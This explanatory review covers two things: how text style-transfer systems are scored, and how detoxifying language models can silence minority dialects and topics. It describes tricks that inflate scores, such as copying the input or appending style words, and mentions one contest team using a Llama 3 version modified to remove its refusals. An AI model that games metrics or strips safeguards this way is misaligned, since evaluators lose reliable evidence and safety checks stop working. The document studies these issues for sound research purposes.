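A rewrite can score high for meaning and still change it. One source sentence ends with "I want to tell you all", which could mean telling everything or telling everyone. AuthorMix's version, "I have a message for all of you", keeps only the second meaning but scored 0.905. In another sentence, AuthorMix replaced a neutral "he said" with "he muttered" for one author and "he exclaimed" for another, changing how the speaker talked along with the style.

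The researchers also found that AuthorMix dropped clauses from long passages, copied verse almost word for word, and changed plain sentences too little. If it treated "The food was terrible and the service was slow" like the plain sentences in the test, the result would probably keep both complaints but would hardly sound like the target author.

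## How is a rewrite scored, and what can the score hide?

Researchers usually give a system's rewrites three automatic scores, for the attribute, content preservation and fluency. The scores are easy to compute, but a system can get respectable averages on all three without producing a single good rewrite. The content preservation score can also fall when a system makes exactly the change the user asked for.

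### The usual measures

To score the attribute, researchers train a classifier on the labelled collections and report the share of rewrites that it assigns to the target value. This share, called the system's accuracy, depends on the classifier. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 papers and found that 14 used a small convolutional network. On the Shakespeare data, such a network labelled 83.5 per cent of test sentences correctly, while RoBERTa, a much larger pretrained model, reached 90.4 per cent. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) warns that accuracy figures from different papers may not be comparable, because each paper trains its own classifier.

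The most common measure of content preservation is Bleu, which, as Hu and colleagues note, comes from machine translation. It counts the word sequences that a rewrite shares with a comparison text:

Bleu = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the rewrite's n-word sequences that also occur in the comparison text, and B lowers the score of rewrites that are shorter than that text. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The comparison text in translation is a human translation, but in style transfer it is often the source text, because few datasets include human rewrites.

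The negative review "the food was terrible and the service was slow" could be rewritten as the positive "the food was delicious and the service was quick". The two versions share 7 of 9 words, 5 of 8 word pairs, 3 of 7 three-word sequences and 1 of 6 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 43.

Other measures compare embeddings. A model turns the two texts into vectors u and v, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. BERTScore compares the vectors of individual words instead. BLEURT is a model trained to predict how similar people would find two texts.

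For fluency, most researchers who measure it at all use perplexity, which shows how predictable a language model finds a text of n words:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Krishna and colleagues point out that unnatural sentences made of common words also tend to have low perplexity, so a low score doesn't reliably indicate fluent text. Perplexity also has no upper limit, so a few very strange sentences can dominate an average.

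They replaced it with a classifier trained on sentences that people had marked as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier accepted 89.7 per cent of the human reference sentences in the formality data. In the Shakespeare data, it accepted only 79.1 per cent of the human sentences but 85.2 per cent of the outputs of STRAP, the researchers' own paraphrasing system. This is probably because the classifier was trained on modern English and marks some of Shakespeare's grammar as unacceptable.

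These habits have lasted, and Liu and Koehn still relied on a style classifier and Bleu in 2026.

### High scores without a rewrite

A system that copies its input gets a perfect BLEU score against the source. Krishna and colleagues give the example of answering every request for Shakespearean English with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?", which scores high on style and fluency. A reader who sees the style, fluency and content scores together for a single sentence would notice either trick.

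Cao and colleagues argued in 2020 that a system could also cheat in a way that is harder to spot, by just adding style words to the source, according to *Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025). If the example review becomes "the food was terrible and the service was slow awesome", its Bleu against the source is 88, twice that of the proper positive version. A classifier that gives enough weight to "awesome" would also accept it as positive.

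*Style Transfer for Texts* describes a trick that works on a whole batch of outputs. The system uses its own classifier to find rewrites that still have the wrong sentiment, then replaces each one with a copy of the right-sentiment rewrite in the batch that has the highest Bleu with the source. One customer's hotel complaint might therefore be paired with the rewrite of another customer's complaint.

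This raised the measured accuracy to 100 per cent. BLEU against the source changed no more than it does between two training runs of the same system, and BLEU against human rewrites rose. The paper nevertheless recommends adding the comparison with human rewrites to the usual scores and creating datasets with several human versions of each sentence.

A system that copies its input unchanged can score well even against human references, because people who rewrite a review tend to keep many of its words. On the Yelp test sentences, the unchanged source overlapped with the human references about twice as much as the outputs of Delete-and-Retrieve did.

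A score may also be partly luck. The same paper retrained several systems from scratch, five times each, and found that accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points between runs and Bleu by up to 8 points. The ranges of different systems overlapped considerably. Most of the published results it compared them with came from a single run, so a lead of two or three points may disappear on retraining.

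A system's scores also depend on its settings. Mir and colleagues ran three systems at a range of settings and found that content preservation and naturalness fell as the style change became stronger. Two of the systems performed about equally well over the whole range, but a researcher who tested one at a setting for weak style change and the other at a setting for strong change could easily have concluded that they were very different.

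### Why averages mislead

Suppose two systems each rewrite 100 sentences. System A returns 50 exact copies of its input and 50 unrelated sentences in the target style. System B returns 50 perfect rewrites and 50 outputs with the wrong style and the wrong content.

| Outputs | Right attribute | Content kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 copies | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| A: 50 unrelated sentences | 50 | 0 | 0 |
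| **A: total** | **50** | **50** | **0** |
| B: 50 perfect rewrites | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B: 50 failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B: total** | **50** | **50** | **50** |

Systems A and B both average 50 per cent for the attribute and 50 per cent for content, but B succeeds half of the time and A never does. No formula that combines the two averages can distinguish the systems, because their averages are the same.

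Krishna and colleagues built a system like A to show that this happens with real data. For each sentence, it either copies the input or returns a random sentence from the target collection. They scored it on formality and combined the three averages with a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), as some earlier work had done. The system narrowly beat the two best published systems, one of which was a version of Subramanian and colleagues' back-translation system.

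Their remedy is to combine the scores for each sentence before averaging:

J = (1/|X|) Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

X is the set of test sentences and |X| is their number. ACC(x) is 1 if the classifier finds the target style in the rewrite of x and 0 otherwise, and FL(x) is 1 if the rewrite is acceptable English and 0 otherwise. SIM(x) is an embedding similarity. A fluent rewrite in the right style with a similarity of 0.8 therefore adds 0.8 to the sum, while a copy in the wrong style adds nothing. These are the results for formality, with J multiplied by 100:

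| System | Accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the source | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or pick at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Back-translation | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

The fake system was worse than back-translation at both style and content. It had a higher geometric mean only because people had written all its sentences, so nearly all were fluent.

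The product of the three averages is almost the same for the fake system (20.4) and back-translation (20.2), but J is only 7.3 for the fake system and 20.0 for back-translation. Back-translation's J is close to its product because its successes at style, content and fluency fall on the same sentences about as often as chance would predict. The fake system's J is much lower than its product because most of the sentences that keep the content have the wrong style.

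Only 5 of the 23 surveyed papers combined their measures, and only 3 reported how well individual sentences scored on all the measures together. Those three relied on human ratings, following the method of Li and colleagues.

J inherits the errors of the three measures it combines, of which similarity is the least trustworthy. Even the human references score only 83.8 on formality and 70.5 on the Shakespeare data, because the classifiers reject some of them.

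### A faithful rewrite can score worse than a false one

A similarity score falls with every difference between two texts, including the change the user wanted. If the target for the example review is formality, one rewrite might be "the meal was of poor quality and the staff took a considerable time to serve us". It is formal and keeps both complaints, but its Bleu is 0 because it shares only four words and one word pair with the source, and no sequence of three or more words. Another rewrite, "the food was terrible and the service was free", has a Bleu of 86, although it is no more formal than the source and replaces a complaint with a false claim.

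Embedding-based measures, which are meant to compare meanings instead of words, can also misjudge whether a rewrite keeps the content. Pauli and colleagues give an example in which the task is to make "I don't appreciate your lack of effort" more polite. One candidate expresses concern about the effort being put forth, which preserves the criticism. Another, "I would appreciate less effort in the area", asks for the opposite of what the writer wanted. Human annotators rated the second candidate poorly for content, but both the word-based and the embedding-based measures scored it higher than the first.

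Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model on 8,327 examples, each containing a source text and two versions written by a language model. One version keeps the facts but changes the style, usually becoming much wordier. The other is a near-copy with one altered fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium in the abstract of a physics paper. The embedding model rated the near-copy as more similar to the source in 99.58 per cent of cases. The average similarity to the source was 0.99 for the false near-copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites.

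The test is harsh on the faithful versions, because the model penalised length and they average 574 words, while the sources average only 116. But length doesn't explain the whole gap, since the near-copy still scored 0.12 higher on average in the quarter of examples where the faithful version had grown least.

Adeola then retrained the model to place the faithful version closer to the source than the near-copy. The average similarity of the faithful versions rose to 0.03 above that of the near-copies. But the model still rated the near-copy as more similar in about 71 per cent of cases. The average was higher only because large successes on a minority of examples outweighed many small failures. The retrained model also began to penalise texts that merely left something out, which made it worse at recognising that a shorter sentence follows from a longer one.

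Another approach hides the attribute before measuring similarity. Mir and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the labelled reviews, collected the words that influenced it most, such as "horrible" and "marvelous", and replaced them with a placeholder in both source and rewrite. With the adjectives masked, "the food was terrible and the service was slow" and its positive version become identical, and Bleu rises from 43 to 100.

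Masking words, like deleting them, can remove some content. If "slow", "quick" and "friendly" are all on the list, the measure can't detect when a rewrite replaces a complaint about speed with praise for friendliness. A fixed list also ignores context. Mir and colleagues give the example of "dog", which is an insult in "That man is a dog" but plain content in "That is a man with a dog". For formality, where almost any word may change, they expect low content scores even for good systems.

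### Do the scores agree with human judgement?

Researchers check an automatic measure by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same rewrites. But human raters also find it difficult to separate style from content. When Mir and colleagues asked three crowd workers to rate how well rewritten Yelp reviews kept the content, their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Masking the style words raised it to 0.30. For naturalness, raters agreed more when they picked the more natural of two texts than when they scored each text from 1 to 5.

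The automatic measures of content correlated moderately with the ratings of masked texts. Averaged over three systems, the correlation was 0.43 for BLEU and 0.48 for the best measure, Word Mover's Distance, which calculates how far the word vectors of one text would have to move to match those of the other. The margins of error were about 0.05, so this advantage is small.

Mir and colleagues also scored style by the change in the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no output. A rewrite that raises the probability of "positive" from 0.10 to 0.45 is a failure under the usual accuracy score but a gain of 0.35 under theirs. This raised the correlation with human ratings of style only from 0.54 to 0.56. Perplexity showed no significant correlation with human ratings of naturalness, which is a good reason to stop using it for single sentences.

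Adeola reports that, on other tasks, Babakov and colleagues (2022) found that the measures of content preservation closest to human judgement were based on natural language inference, which estimates whether one text implies another. AuthorMix uses this kind of measure in its reward. It suits tasks where the rewrite should be a paraphrase, but it makes little sense for sentiment transfer, where a correct rewrite contradicts its source.

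In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) evaluated many systems that make toxic text less offensive. They found only a weak correlation between automatic and human scores, and its strength depended on the type of system. They still consider BERTScore and ChrF, which counts shared character sequences, usable to some extent in place of human ratings. However, automatic measures tended to be less reliable for the better systems, which are the ones researchers most need to compare.

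Similarity measures often agree with human ratings even though they are unsuited to the task, and Pauli and colleagues suspected that the test data explained why. In the outputs of older systems, the rewrites that copied most of the source also happened to keep the content best, so counting shared words worked. Human rewrites rarely contain serious content errors, so they don't test whether a measure can detect such errors.

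They therefore built a test set of 500 samples to separate similarity from content preservation. Each source has two rewrites. One changes the style strongly and keeps the content. The other stays closer to the source's wording but contains an error, such as a swapped, missing or invented detail. The researchers wrote 100 of the samples by hand, for sentiment and toxicity. GPT-4o-mini generated the rest, which cover politeness, formality, persuasiveness and catchy headlines. Three annotators rated every sample and agreed well about content.

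The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the rewrites matched the human ranking. The first two columns are averages over existing datasets, and all the similarity measures compare the rewrite with its source.

| Measure of content preservation | Outputs of older systems | Human rewrites | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleu | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
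| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 judge, 3 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 judge, 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 judge, 70 billion | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

For sentiment, the correlation between Bleu and human ratings on the new set was −0.79, so people usually gave the higher rating to the rewrite with the lower Bleu. Pauli and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using similarity measures to evaluate style transfer.

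The low figures are partly a result of the design, because the researchers deliberately kept the false rewrites close to the source. The new set shows that the measures can be badly wrong, but not how often they are wrong about ordinary outputs. Still, a current language model can reword a text thoroughly without losing its content, or add a plausible detail to an otherwise faithful version, so its outputs may well resemble the new set more than they resemble the clumsy sentences of 2018.

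Comparing rewrites with human references instead of the source, as *Style Transfer for Texts* suggests, did not help in these experiments. On a set of outputs from formality transfer systems, Bleu's correlation with human ratings was 0.52 when it used the source and 0.20 when it used a reference. A text has many good rewrites, and Bleu gives lower scores to those that differ from the single reference.

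### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a rewrite if it is given the source, the rewrite and the requested style, and is prompted for a score. Unlike a similarity measure, it can take the requested change into account. Yet earlier studies by Lai and colleagues in 2023 and Ostheimer and colleagues in 2024 found such judges only about as good as similarity measures. The results of Pauli and colleagues suggest that the test data explain this finding. On the outputs of older systems, their largest judge also did slightly worse than BERTScore. It was clearly better only on rewrites with content errors that a similarity measure could miss.

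The judge's size mattered a great deal. The smallest judge was little better than BLEURT on the new test set, and a version with one billion parameters failed to answer in the required format more than half of the time. The largest judge did somewhat better on the samples from GPT-4o-mini than on the handwritten ones. Its correlations were between 0.74 and 0.82 on the former, compared with 0.72 for sentiment and 0.69 for toxicity on the latter. This may be because errors that a language model inserts on request are easier for another language model to find, but the tasks also differ, and there were only 50 handwritten samples each for sentiment and toxicity.

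For researchers who can't run a large judge, Pauli and colleagues propose a measure called LogProb. It asks no question and reads off the probabilities that a small model gives to the words of the rewrite:

C = (1/n) Σ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

The three values are the probabilities of the i-th word after an instruction to rewrite the source in the target style, to paraphrase it, or to repeat it. A word is justified if it is likely after at least one of these instructions. If "free" appears where the source has "slow", it is unlikely after all three and lowers the score. An omission should be harder to detect, because missing words add no probabilities to the average.

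With a 3-billion-parameter model, LogProb reached a correlation of 0.54 on the new test set, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary judge of the same size. It did well on formality (0.71) but was useless for sentiment (−0.08). At 8 billion parameters, the ordinary judge was slightly better.

Judging the strength of a style was harder than judging content. On five existing datasets, the average correlation with human ratings of style was 0.46 for the largest judge and 0.32 for the one with 8 billion parameters. The style version of LogProb measures how much more likely the words become when the instruction names the target style. It beat the largest judge on three of the five datasets, but on one set of simplified sentences its scores had no relation to the human ratings. Pauli and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test measures of style separately for each task. They tried only one prompt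 for their judges, so a better prompt might change the ranking.

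## What is lost when toxicity is removed?

Toxicity is a harder test for style transfer than formality, because the toxic part of a text is sometimes its whole message. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) count language as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Detoxification can mean rewriting an existing text or changing a language model so that its output is less toxic. Readers can see what a rewritten comment has lost by comparing it with the original. Damage to a model is harder to notice, because it may consist of things the model now seldom writes.

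### Insults, rude complaints and threats

Many toxic sentences make a claim and add an insult to it. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) includes an Arabic sentence that accuses people of killing a man and then walking in his funeral, and ends with an obscene name for them. The detoxified version keeps the accusation but cuts the name, and with it some of the writer's contempt.

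The swear word in a rude complaint often expresses the complaint itself, so a rewrite has to replace the word, not just delete it. For example, a Spanish sentence from the same collection says, roughly, that this country is going to shit. Its calmer but equally pessimistic rewrite says that things are going very badly in this country.

Neither treatment works for a threat, such as the invented example "Come here again and I'll break your legs." A polite version, "I would advise you not to return, for the sake of your legs", is still a threat. "Please don't come here again" is harmless, but it leaves out the violence that the writer wanted the reader to fear. A sentence that uses a slur to call a group inferior raises the same problem. Replacing the slur with a neutral name keeps the claim that the group is inferior, and removing that claim leaves nothing. On the strict reading of "depend",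 everything in such a text depends on the toxicity, so a rewrite has no content to keep.

Some cases are less clear. In one pair from the contest's rating interface, "you have proven to be an arse hole" becomes a statement that the person is unpleasant. The original message was itself an insult, and the rewrite is a milder one. In another pair, "your lying crazy leader" becomes "their lying and selfish leader". This removes the link between the leader and the person addressed, which wasn't needed to make the text polite.

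### How many toxic sentences can people rewrite?

Early systems had no matched pairs to learn from. In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018), dos Santos and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder on separate collections of offensive and inoffensive posts from Twitter and Reddit. Their system beat an earlier style-transfer system on two of three automatic measures. Later systems deleted the toxic words, or masked them and used a language model to fill the gaps. Dementieva and colleagues report that fine-tuning on matched pairs gave the best results, particularly in English.

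Much of that data comes from ParaDetox, a procedure that Logacheva and colleagues introduced in 2022. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) describes its three steps. One annotator rewrites a toxic sentence politely, or skips it if no non-toxic version is possible. Other annotators check whether the two sentences mean the same thing, and whether the new one is still offensive. The English training set has 11,939 sentence pairs.

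The collections leave out much of the hardest material. Dementieva and colleagues included sentences with vulgar or profane words whose message was neutral or toxic, but excluded hateful ones that directly insulted individuals or groups. People still often could not rewrite the sentences that remained. The table combines Dementieva and colleagues' counts with those from *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) and, for Japanese, from *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025).

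| Language | Texts considered | Rewritten or judged rewritable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,031 | 75% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Japanese | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

Only some of the remaining texts were impossible to rewrite. Some of the Chinese texts were not toxic, and Amharic annotators could reject a tweet as hate speech, as normal speech or as too unclear to label. The Hindi total includes duplicates and very short posts that the researchers removed. The Japanese figures are more informative, because the annotator rejected most of the other 2,888 sentences for being toxic throughout. That is more than 41 per cent of all the sentences considered. The sentences came from a fully anonymous forum, which may explain the high share.

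The more toxic a sentence is, the less likely it is to have a faithful rewrite. Before collecting French sentence pairs, researchers used Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to select Reddit sentences that could be detoxified. It rejected about half of those with a toxicity score of 75 or more out of 100, but only 22 per cent of those with scores from 50 to 75. The share of toxic language that people can rewrite therefore depends on where the texts come from and how much the researchers filtered out beforehand.

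Successful rewrites can also lose tone or emotional intensity. A French linguist rewrote 600 sentences by hand, and a second language model compared each with its source. It rated 10.8 per cent as having the same content, 61.6 per cent as slightly different in tone, 24.3 per cent as less emotionally intense and 3.3 per cent as having lost content. The 2025 overview describes this as strong content preservation, which is fair if the intensity is part of the toxicity. But the intensity is part of the content if, for example, someone swears about a cancelled operation because they want the reader to know how angry they are.

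### The TextDetox contests

The 2024 TextDetox contest covered nine languages. Teams first received training pairs in English and Russian only, and later 400 pairs in every language. Their systems rewrote 600 toxic sentences per language. Crowd workers judged 17 teams' rewrites of 100 sentences in each language. They said which version was more offensive, whether both meant the same thing, and whether each was intelligible and correct.

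| Language | Human rewrites | Best system | Deleting listed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.470 |
| Spanish | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.551 |
| German | 0.715 | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| Arabic | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.649 |
| Russian | 0.797 | 0.839 | 0.491 |
| Ukrainian | 0.902 | 0.840 | 0.598 |
| Hindi | 0.965 | 0.873 | 0.653 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.838 | 0.426 |
| Amharic | 0.852 | 0.724 | 0.629 |

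A system beat the human rewrites in five of the nine languages. However, each figure in the third column is the best of up to 17 entries on only 100 sentences, so the small leads may be luck. The clearest lead is in German, where the human rewrites lost points partly for fluency, probably because the instructions had allowed minor mistakes.

These scores are the product of the average ratings for toxicity, content and fluency, so they don't measure how often a single rewrite passed all three tests. An unchanged copy would score about 0.5 rather than zero, because it gets half a point for toxicity when judges find neither version more offensive, and full marks for content and fluency.

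Teams that did well in one language did not always do well in another. The team that came first in English, using the Chinese chatbot Kimi, scored only 0.340 in Hindi. Judges found its Hindi rewrites fluent and much less offensive, but found that only 36 per cent kept the source's meaning. The team with the best average score, 0.774, used a version of Llama 3 that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. The human rewrites averaged 0.851. An ordinary chatbot presumably sometimes refuses to rewrite an abusive sentence.

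Deleting a swear word can change what a text means. In English, the deletion baseline's outputs had an average automatic similarity of 0.956 to their sources, but judges said that only 63 per cent of the outputs kept the meaning.

In 2025 the contest added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Teams received no training pairs for these six. The organisers scored the entries with automatic measures and with language-model judges instead of crowd workers.

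| | Nine earlier languages | Six new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites, automatic score | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| Best system, automatic score | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| Unchanged source, automatic score | 0.475 | 0.482 |
| Human rewrites, model judge | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| Best system, model judge | 0.812 | 0.722 |
| Unchanged source, model judge | 0.432 | 0.429 |

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes the entry that led both automatic rankings, a fine-tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The best automatic score for each language ranged from 0.491 for Amharic to 0.802 for French. No system beat the human rewrites on these measures, but the measures partly compare each output with the human rewrites, which gives those rewrites an advantage.

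The model judge narrowed the gap and scored some systems' rewrites above the human ones in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. Hebrew had the widest margin, 0.681 against 0.528. But the organisers had trained the judge only on ratings from the nine earlier languages, so its accuracy on Hebrew is unknown. The Hebrew "human" rewrites were also language-model drafts corrected by people.

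The detoxification contest did not return in 2026. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), from the lab that hosted it, lists five tasks, including text watermarking and the detection of machine-written text, but not detoxification. Work on measurement continued with *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2026), which compared measures of detoxification in the nine languages of the 2024 contest and found some that agree much better with human ratings than earlier measures did.

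All the contest sentences had a human rewrite, so the results don't show what a system does with a threat. *DetoxLLM* (2024) included such inputs in a test of 200 texts. Where a rewrite was possible, raters found 67.5 per cent of DetoxLLM's responses non-toxic and faithful in meaning, compared with 40.6 per cent for a model trained on ParaDetox. Where no rewrite was possible, they accepted any non-toxic response that wasn't a generic statement, and DetoxLLM produced 55 per cent less toxic output than the other model. A system that always returns a rewrite must fail on these texts, either by leaving the toxicity in or by inventing a harmless message that the author never wrote.

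### Detoxifying a model

A language model learns toxic language from its training data, so one remedy is to clean the data. Developers usually discard toxic documents, but *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes rewriting them to keep the rest of their content for training. According to the paper, strong controls damage fluency or meaning, while weak ones leave subtle toxicity behind.

Welbl and colleagues tested three ways to make a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. They filtered its training data at different thresholds, the strictest of which kept only 22 per cent of the documents. They generated up to four outputs and picked one that a classifier rated harmless. They also used a classifier to guide the model as it generated text. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. The model generated 25 continuations of each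 toxic prompt, and the chance that at least one was toxic fell from 87 per cent to 8 per cent when they combined the strictest data filter with the output filter.

People also found the detoxified models less toxic, but they increasingly disagreed with the Perspective classifier's remaining flags. After strong detoxification, most of the texts it scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms.

Some of this would happen with any imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 180 of them and 8 harmless texts. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts, it flags 4 or 5 of them and about 10 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Lowering the score further would then mainly suppress harmless texts.

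The false alarms were systematic, however. Of the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Dialect also skewed the classifier's scores. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, these scores put the filtered model's chance of a toxic continuation at 22 per cent after tweets in African American English and 14 per cent after tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both, although they saw only 100 samples per setting.

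### Who bears the cost?

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how detoxification affected a version of GPT-2. They compared its performance on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and harmless tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One method of guided writing made all these tweets harder for the model to predict. Its perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on those mentioning minorities.

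The perplexity gap between dialects grew with the strength of detoxification. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, and part of the general rise in perplexity probably came from training the detoxifiers on news comments and testing them on tweets. But this mismatch alone is unlikely to explain why the gap kept growing.

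Human judges also noticed the difference in the models' writing. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowd workers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. In one such prompt, a speaker tells a man "I might be a Virgin", and two of the models continued with "in heaven".

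Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern with filtered training data. Their model's average loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, rose most on text about or by marginalised groups. The original model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group tested, but the loss on these sentences rose the most.

These measures can also miss serious damage, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters that reject a model's outputs. Suppose that the filter accepts a text x with probability a(x), which is never below ε. If p(x) is the model's original probability for x, the probability after filtering is

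p′(x) = p(x) · a(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and a(x) is at least ε, the loss on a text of n words can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n per word. A filter that rejects 99 per cent of all texts about actresses has ε = 0.01. For texts of 100 words, the loss would rise by no more than 0.046 per word, which looks negligible even though such texts have almost disappeared. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of harm, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

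### How the classifier learns the wrong lesson

All these methods rely on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. Xu and colleagues trace the harm to spurious correlations in the labels, which they attribute to two causes. First, annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Second, many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for these groups are more common in the toxic examples. The word "gay" then becomes evidence of toxicity, just as "pizza" became evidence of a positive review. Better annotators would correct the mistaken labels but wouldn't remove the second correlation, because a comment that attacks gay people is correctly labelled toxic.

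Suppose that 30 per cent of the training comments that mention gay people are attacks, and that 5 per cent of all other comments are toxic. A crude classifier that looks only for the word "gay" gives a comment a 70 per cent chance of being harmless if the word is there, and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. Now suppose that a detoxification method multiplies the probability of each possible sentence by the classifier's estimate that it is harmless, raised to the power ω. The setting ω determines the strength of detoxification. Compared with other sentences, those mentioning gay people become less likely by a factor of

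(0.70 / 0.95)^ω

This is 0.74 for ω = 1 and about 0.05 for ω = 10. At ω = 10, detoxification makes "my gay neighbour baked us a cake" about twenty times rarer relative to the same sentence without "gay", although both are harmless. Real classifiers also use the other words, which weakens the effect. But as long as "gay" adds to the toxicity score, stronger detoxification makes the bias worse.

Data filtering has the same effect. If the classifier overestimates the toxicity of texts about gay people, the filter discards too many of these texts, and the model has fewer examples from which to learn how people write about gay lives in ordinary contexts.

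### Can toxic training data help?

Filtering also removes knowledge that is useful for avoiding toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on filtered data produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore added toxic text to the training data, expecting the model to form a clearer representation of toxicity that would be easier to suppress afterwards.

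Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some unrelated feature, moving one unit along the toxicity direction also moves the model 0.8 units along the direction of the other feature. In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of it brought its entanglement down towards the average of the others, about 0.8.

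Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. They trained each mixture twice. To detoxify the models, they used probes to find the 30 attention heads that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted the activations of these heads while the model wrote. (An attention head is a component that passes information between words.)

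The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
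| C4 only, medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength, but medium and strong steering also raised its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. On the ToxiGen prompts, the 4chan model was still clearly less toxic, scoring 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while the other model scored 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model had no advantage at those same losses, scoring 14.28 to the other model's 13.33.

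Li and colleagues found stronger evidence when they detoxified the models by further training with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, models whose original data was 10 per cent 4chan scored 27.45 for toxicity on ToxiGen and 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 38.86 and 29.67 for models trained without 4chan. The loss was almost the same with and without 4chan (2.73 and 2.71). Including 4chan helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, where it lowered toxicity by about two points on each set.

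Steered toxicity was lowest with 10 per cent toxic data and rose again with more. The researchers say developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

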